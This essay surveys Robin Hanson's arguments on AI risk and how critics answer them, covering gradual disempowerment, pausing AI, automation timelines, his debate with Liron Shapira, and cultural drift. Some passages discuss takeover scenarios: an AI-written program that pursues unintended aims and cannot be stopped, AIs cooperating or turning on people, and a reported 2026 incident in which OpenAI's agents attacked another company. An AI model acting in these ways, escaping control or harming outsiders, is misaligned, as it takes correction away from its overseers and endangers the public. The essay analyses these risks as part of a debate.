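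Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this danger also faces people who do own something. In their view, economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because neither can run without people. Workers earn the money they spend as consumers, and states depend on their citizens' labor and taxes. If AI replaces most workers, a state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that gain from the change can use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which brings them more wealth.

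Humans might at first stay comfortable while losing their say over how the economy develops. Later, AI activity could raise the price of land and energy until many people could not afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues also note that governments have seized property before, but that states have always needed people and so tended to collapse when they failed to meet people's basic needs. AI could remove that limit by making states less dependent on people.

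This is a serious problem for Hanson because the AIs, or the people who profit from them, could change the law instead of breaking it. Property rights among AIs might stay secure while taxes, land rules and inflation used up human savings. In 2023 Hanson accepted that AIs' wealth might grow relative to humans' until people no longer ran civilization, even if everyone kept to the rules, but he thought people could still live comfortably. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons why that comfort might not last once people have lost their influence.

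The philosopher Petr Jedlička objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that people would fight back. He says that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the decline worse but ignore feedback that would slow it, such as organized opposition. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect pressure in one part of society to weaken resistance in the others. Jedlička is right that people are unlikely to accept irrelevance quietly. But major conflict over AI would also upset Hanson's peaceful transition, since his retirees are safe only while the law holds.

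### Pausing and regulating AI

A few weeks before the interview, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Hanson told the hosts that nobody would know much more after six months, and that the pause would mainly give governments time to pass a law extending it.

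He compared this with nuclear power. He said that around 1970, regulators began to demand more safety whenever a plant had money to spare, so nuclear power could never become cheaper than the alternatives. The public accepted this because it stayed afraid. He expected the same with AI, because people fear that AIs will be different and outcompete them, and no test result can rule that out. He thought the reassurance they want would be impossible for decades at least.

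Hanson also thought a pause would be hard to enforce. The basic software was already public, and a ban on billion-dollar projects would leave many smaller ones running. If only some countries took part, the United States would lose its lead. But he said he would oppose a pause even if it could be enforced worldwide.

His reason concerned the very long run. Experts and officials around the world increasingly talk to one another and adopt the same policies, as he thinks they did with nuclear power, human genetic engineering and Covid. People like this because it reduces conflict, but he fears it could lead to a civilization that blocks every large change and finally forbids anyone to leave for another star, because it could not control colonists. He admitted that the alternative would be competitive, sometimes violent, and full of descendants who would seem alien to us.

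Hanson's two objections weaken each other. If AI is too widely available to ban, the world is less likely to stop it forever, and if officials can quietly agree to stop a technology everywhere, a pause is more practical than he says. He could answer that a partial ban would do the most harm because it would hold back only the countries that obey it. But that is an argument for a better agreement, and he rejected even a worldwide one.

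His opposition to a pause also fits badly with his advice to Hanania to save resources, watch for a dangerous system, and be ready to act once one appeared. Stopping work on such a system is an obvious way to act. Hanson did support some rules. In Quillette he suggested that lawmakers extend liability, and perhaps require insurance, where an AI failure could hurt outsiders more than the organization that made the AI. That would give companies a reason to prevent ordinary accidents, but it would do much less to prevent a disaster that left nobody able to sue or pay.

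## Doom Debates, 2024, and later interviews: timelines, intelligence and Hanson's present worries

Hanson puts the chance that AI will destroy humanity at under 1 percent. In July 2024 he defended that figure for two hours on Doom Debates, a podcast whose host, Liron Shapira, puts it near 50 percent. People in this debate use P(doom) to mean the probability a person gives for AI causing human extinction or a comparable disaster. Shapira (2024), in *Robin Hanson vs. Liron Shapira*, calls Hanson one of his biggest intellectual influences and says the episode continues Hanson's 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. Shapira later spent five hours reviewing the recording and published *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis* (2024), which includes arguments he thought of only after the debate and that Hanson therefore couldn't answer on air.

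During the debate, Shapira objected to Hanson's list of seven unlikely steps. He said anyone can make a position look improbable by breaking it into enough parts, and that he could do the same to the claim that all will go well. Hanson replied that Shapira would have to name an underlying event that would make all the steps happen together. Shapira's candidate is a rapid rise in general intelligence, far past the human level and inside a single system. Most of their other disagreements depend on whether that can happen.

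### When AI will be able to do most jobs

Hanson told Shapira that the number he cares about most is the share of jobs that machines can do more cheaply than people. He thought it "not at all crazy" that people might still do some jobs better in 2100.

Hanson had already studied how fast machines take over jobs in *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (2020), written with Keller Scholl. They collected 1,505 expert ratings of how automated 832 types of American job were between 1999 and 2019, and looked for job features that predicted the ratings. The best 25 features explained about 55 percent of the variation. These features made sense for traditional kinds of automation, and they stayed the same over the 20 years. Jobs did become more automated, but apparently because they had changed in ways that suited machines. Increases in automation predicted neither lower pay nor fewer workers.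 This is good evidence against the claim, made in the 2010s, that an AI revolution had already reached the job market, but the data end three years before ChatGPT appeared.

In February 2024 Hanson discussed reaching full human-level AI in 60 to 90 years on the AI podcast The Cognitive Revolution, according to the episode's notes. This is somewhat sooner than the century or more he had given AI Impacts in 2019. He also talked about a pause in innovation that could last several centuries. According to the notes, his case against a sudden jump is that automation grows steadily even though computing power grows exponentially.

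Ege Erdil, a forecaster who cofounded a startup that aims to automate all work, criticized this approach on Patel's podcast in 2025. AI had automated only a tiny share of the economy, he said, so anyone who extends that trend, as Hanson likes to do, will conclude that full automation is centuries away. Suppose AI had gone from doing none of the world's work to doing 1 percent of it in ten years. At that rate, it would need another 990 years to do the rest. If its share doubled every two years instead, it would need about 13. While the share is still tiny, it is hard to tell which kind of growth to expect. Hanson can answer that computers have improved exponentially for decades and automation has still advanced slowly, but that record comes from machines that each did a narrow task.

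Erdil and his cofounder, Tamay Besiroglu, prefer to count major new abilities. In Besiroglu's account, AI has gained roughly one every three years, learning first to play complex games, then to use language, then to reason and write code. They think several are still missing, such as carrying out long projects. They also think companies can increase computing power only another 1,000 to 10,000 times before it takes up a sizable share of world output. Erdil expected AI that could do every remote job around 2045, and Besiroglu expected it a little sooner. Like Hanson, they doubt foom, a sudden explosion in AI's intelligence, but they expect human-level AI decades before he does.

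Shapira judges AI progress by what systems can do, how well they do it, and in how many fields. He gave the example of Waymo's self-driving cars, which he believed were about ten times safer than human drivers in San Francisco but had so far displaced few of them. In 2024 he expected that within 3 to 10 years, or perhaps 20 or 30 with luck, machines would be able to plan in the real world as well as chess programs plan on a board.

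Hanson's measure is probably the better guide to employment, which can lag far behind what machines can do. Shapira later discussed a failed unemployment forecast of his own, according to the notes to his *Rationalist Podcasts Unite*. But Shapira's measure is better for judging danger, because an AI that can break into computer systems is a threat whether or not it has taken anyone's job.

### Culture, intelligence and the size of the brain

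Shapira sees natural selection, human brains and future AI as the basic engines of change. He counts writing, science and culture as improvements to those engines. Hanson thinks culture belongs beside natural selection, because people have had big brains for half a million years and the ability to learn from one another set them apart from other animals. He defines culture as the ability to watch others, work out what is worth copying, and copy it successfully.

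Shapira asked whether an ape could become a scientist if it grew up with a headset showing an enlightened ape society. Hanson said no, because apes lack the capacity to copy, but he said apes with culture could have done science. In his later analysis, Shapira asked how an ape that copied physicists perfectly could invent relativity. Hanson's definition makes this harder to settle, because working out what is worth copying takes considerable intelligence.

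Shapira's main evidence was the size of the human head. Heads kept getting bigger as humans evolved, until many babies died in childbirth, which suggests that a slightly bigger brain brought large benefits. Childbirth does not limit the size of an AI, so he expects AI to far surpass people soon after it matches them. Hanson agreed that bigger brains were valuable, but he thought a brain a quarter of the size might have supported culture just as well, and that much of the rest may have helped people outwit one another. Shapira replied in his analysis that the same cleverness could be used to design a better tool.

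The size of the human head shows that a bigger brain helped its owner more than it hurt, but not how much a brain several times larger could do, which Hanson said he didn't know. The slow growth of early human populations supports his view that large brains were not enough.

However, one of Hanson's beliefs supports Shapira's argument. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that research on human uniqueness traced language and culture to several modest improvements in the brain rather than to a clearly different design. He took this as evidence against big jumps from single innovations. But if modest changes produced a species that dominates the others, modest changes to an AI might also have very large effects.

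Shapira later drew another argument from Hanson's own account of growth. Hanson had said that growth depends on inventing things and on spreading them, and that spreading usually matters more. Shapira pointed out that one part of a giant AI could pass a discovery to another in under a millisecond. This is a good reason to expect very fast growth, which Hanson already expects, but it does not show that one AI would keep the gains. To keep them, the AI's owner would have to share discoveries instantly among its own machines while withholding them from every rival.

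Shapira also said that in 1970 someone might have credited human skill at chess to culture, since players learn from books and from each other. AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind, later learned the game from its rules alone. Erdil told Patel that people then tried the method on mathematics and other subjects, where it did not work well. Chess has exact rules, so a program can play against itself millions of times. As Hanson would expect, language models became useful across many subjects by learning from human writing, which is stored culture. They have since found mathematical proofs that people had not found, which is closer to what Shapira expected.

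Hanson's remaining doubt was about the word "intelligence". When Shapira described a general ability to reach goals, Hanson asked why that was not just a summary of everything a society can do. He said that better transport doesn't make it much easier to improve transport again, and that Shapira had not shown that intelligence was different.

### Competition and law

Shapira's scenario begins with a business asking a future model how to make more money. The model writes a program, somebody runs it, and the program starts pursuing aims nobody intended and can't be stopped. Hanson compared the model to a consultant. He argued that companies already get bad advice and some of their projects fail, but other people protect themselves, and in future they would have AIs to help. He seemed to accept that a single such system might be dangerous, but not one among billions at a similar level. One reader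 of Shapira's analysis replied that tens of millions of people can form a country, so billions of AIs might cooperate too.

Hanson again used corporations as his example of superintelligence, and this time explained how people survive them. He said companies are far better at designing advertisements than customers are at resisting them, but people still do well because companies compete for their money and politicians for their votes. Shapira replied that corporations are only mildly superintelligent, since they rely on a limited number of human brains, and that they behave partly because they know others can push back. Competition also protects people only while they have money or votes that somebody wants.

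When Hanson repeated that obedience to the law matters more than shared values, Shapira asked about his grandfather's family, who were Jews in Poland. Hanson said that sudden changes in law do happen and that anyone planning to retire somewhere has to think about them. He wants humans and AIs to share the same legal, financial and political systems. He thinks separate ones would be a serious mistake, because AIs would then have less to lose by turning on people.

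Sharing institutions would help, but it is not enough. Germany's Jews shared courts, banks and workplaces with other Germans, but the government changed the law to shut them out. Shapira decided afterward that the discussion of law had been pointless, because the only real question was whether AI would become vastly more intelligent than people. That concedes too much, since the German government had no such advantage over the people it persecuted.

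Shapira also asked whether Hanson was worried that OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted their main training method would not keep a superintelligent AI under control. The method relies on people rating a model's answers, so it stops working when the raters can't tell whether an answer is good. Hanson said companies always admit to hypothetical future problems because it makes them look responsible. He may be right about their motives, but those don't affect whether the method would fail.

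### What evidence would change his mind

Shapira asked what would make Hanson worry about rapid extinction. Hanson said he would look for a substantial rise in the rate at which machines take over job tasks, and a matching rise in revenue for the companies that supply those machines. He would then closely watch the areas where the change was fastest. He did not think people could do much before then, because they need real systems to test.

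Shapira thought this would come too late. He compared people to tigers, which might have noticed the Industrial Revolution but could not have evolved fast enough to survive it. Hanson replied that animals had no way to monitor a threat or coordinate against it, and that he expected growth to speed up over something like five years, not one weekend. Although people can react faster than tigers evolve, five years is not long to notice a trend, agree on what it means and pass laws, especially if some AI systems are working against the effort.

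Revenue has risen very quickly since then. Benjamin Todd (October 2026), in "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it", counts $100 billion in combined annualized revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by July 2026. Forecasters with strong track records had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. OpenAI took in $13.1 billion in 2025, and its annualized revenue reached $25 billion by February 2026, according to a comment on the LessWrong post *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*. Besiroglu had told Patel that $100 billion for OpenAI would not change his views much, but $500 billion would.

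Hanson responded to recent AI progress in *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)* (2026), an interview with Geoff Nielson for Digital Disruption, a podcast by the research firm Info-Tech. He said that excitement about AI has come in bursts about every 30 years for over a century, and he bets that this burst is not the last one before machines can do everything. He forecasts that spending on software will triple and that AI companies will receive 20 percent of it, which will be about half their revenue. He thinks this would affect the economy about as much as the internet did, or a bit more, which is only enough to keep the world economy doubling every 20 years.

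This "ordinary" forecast implies very large AI revenue. If software spending is now about $1 trillion a year, to take a round number, it would rise to $3 trillion. AI companies would get $600 billion of that and $1.2 trillion in total, 12 times what Todd counted, although Hanson may be including hardware makers. AI revenue could therefore keep growing for years without looking unusual to him.

Revenue is also a flawed warning sign. Hanson told Nielson that competition, including from cheap Chinese models, will probably push prices down to cost and leave investors in OpenAI and Anthropic with losses. If so, AI could take over a lot of work while its suppliers earned fairly little. The rate at which machines take over tasks, the other half of his answer, is a better test. He said the most dramatic stories he had heard were about software, and that most people's jobs were not under threat.

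The pattern of past bursts is weak evidence about whether this one is the last, because a century of bursts at 30-year intervals gives only three or four earlier cases. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate odds from a short record, would put the chance that this burst is the last at 17 to 20 percent. That agrees with Hanson's bet, but it is too high to ignore. Hanson says people should prepare for the possibility, and he again recommends insurance against losing a job to a machine.

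He still opposes new rules for AI. He told Nielson that regulation works best when it deals with specific harms that keep happening, and that AI is "not causing problems". The July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company, is the sort of specific harm he had in mind, though he could say one case is too few.

### Descendants and cultural drift

Hanson's recent interviews range well beyond AI risk. In Closer To Truth's *Robin Hanson on the Age of AI and Large Language Models*, made with support from a 2025 conference, he also discussed prediction markets, astrobiology and whether AI could be conscious. Much of what he told Nielson about AI repeats his arguments from 2023, including that AIs will leave humans alone for the same reason that workers leave retirees alone. He still doubts that one machine will suddenly take over.

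Hanson argued more firmly than before that AIs are our descendants. He said evolution has made people suspicious of rivals, even cousins who closely resemble them, but indulgent toward their descendants. He thinks people who fear AI treat it like an alien fleet on its way to Earth, when AIs do not yet exist as rivals and will come from us if they come at all. He argued that in Darwinian terms, a descendant is anything that has some of your features because you passed them on, whether through genes, culture or some new means.

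Seeing AIs as descendants may change how people feel about them, but it does not make them safer. Parents indulge their children partly because children rarely kill them, and a descendant can also be a rival. Hanson accepts that it would be "pretty bad" if AIs killed everyone, but he denies that this would explain why the universe looks empty, since the AIs could still spread through the galaxy. His biggest worry on that scale is a stable world government that forbids expansion, which he had already described on Bankless.

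What has changed most is his view of the next few centuries. He now fears that ems will arrive much later than he had hoped, because of what he calls cultural drift. By this he means that a society's values and habits change in harmful directions because selection among cultures has weakened. He asked Nielson to imagine the habits that help a society thrive as a moving target, with cultures trying to stay close to it. He thinks four things have made this harder:

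| | Three centuries ago | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cultures | Hundreds of thousands, with about 1,000 people each | A few hundred nations at most, with elites who share one culture |
| What happens to failing cultures | Famine, disease or war often ends them | Wealth and peace keep them going |
| How fast the world changes | The economy doubles every 1,000 years | It doubles every 20 years |
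| Attitude to cultural change | People resist it | People admire those who cause it |

Hanson's clearest evidence is falling birth rates, since it is strange for a species to shrink while it is rich, healthy and at peace. He expects population to fall, innovation to slow, and insular groups with many children, such as the Amish and ultra-Orthodox Jews, to replace the present civilization. He says these two groups have doubled every 20 years for a century, as Christians did in the Roman Empire. A group of two million that kept growing at that rate would pass eight billion in 240 years. But it would have to stay insular through 12 doublings, and Hanson admits that such groups might lose their distinct culture as they grew richer.

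Falling birth rates are a real problem, but only one trend, and Hanson said it is harder to be sure about the others. His ranking of the dangers also depends on his long timeline for AI. If machines can do most jobs by 2045, as Erdil expects, no insular group will have time to take over first. Hanson agrees that AIs could end the shortage of workers by multiplying, but he thinks they might inherit our single world culture and drift too. He suggests letting competition for profit shape AI society completely, without regulation by people who love or fear AIs too much.

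That is in some tension with his plan for keeping humans safe, in which people and AIs share legal and financial systems. He blames cultural drift on travel, talk and trade, which merged the world's cultures, and a shared economy would bring more of all three.

Hanson is also less relaxed about some descendants than others. He told Nielson that he does not much mind if the future rejects his values, but that he would be sad to see the Amish discard democracy, gender equality and open inquiry. By his own definition, future Amish are our descendants at least as much as AIs are. He prefers some descendants to others because he cares about what each would keep, and people worry about the values of AI for the same reason.

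Hanson most wants to save abstract knowledge, and he hopes language models will help. Scholars in different fields often contradict each other without noticing. Models trained on all their work could find and resolve the contradictions, and Hanson thinks later civilizations would be less willing to throw away such a unified body of knowledge. When Nielson asked whether people might then stop arguing, Hanson agreed that it was a risk. He said it had happened some 3,000 years ago, when the first famous writers appeared and later scholars spent their time interpreting them instead of learning new things.
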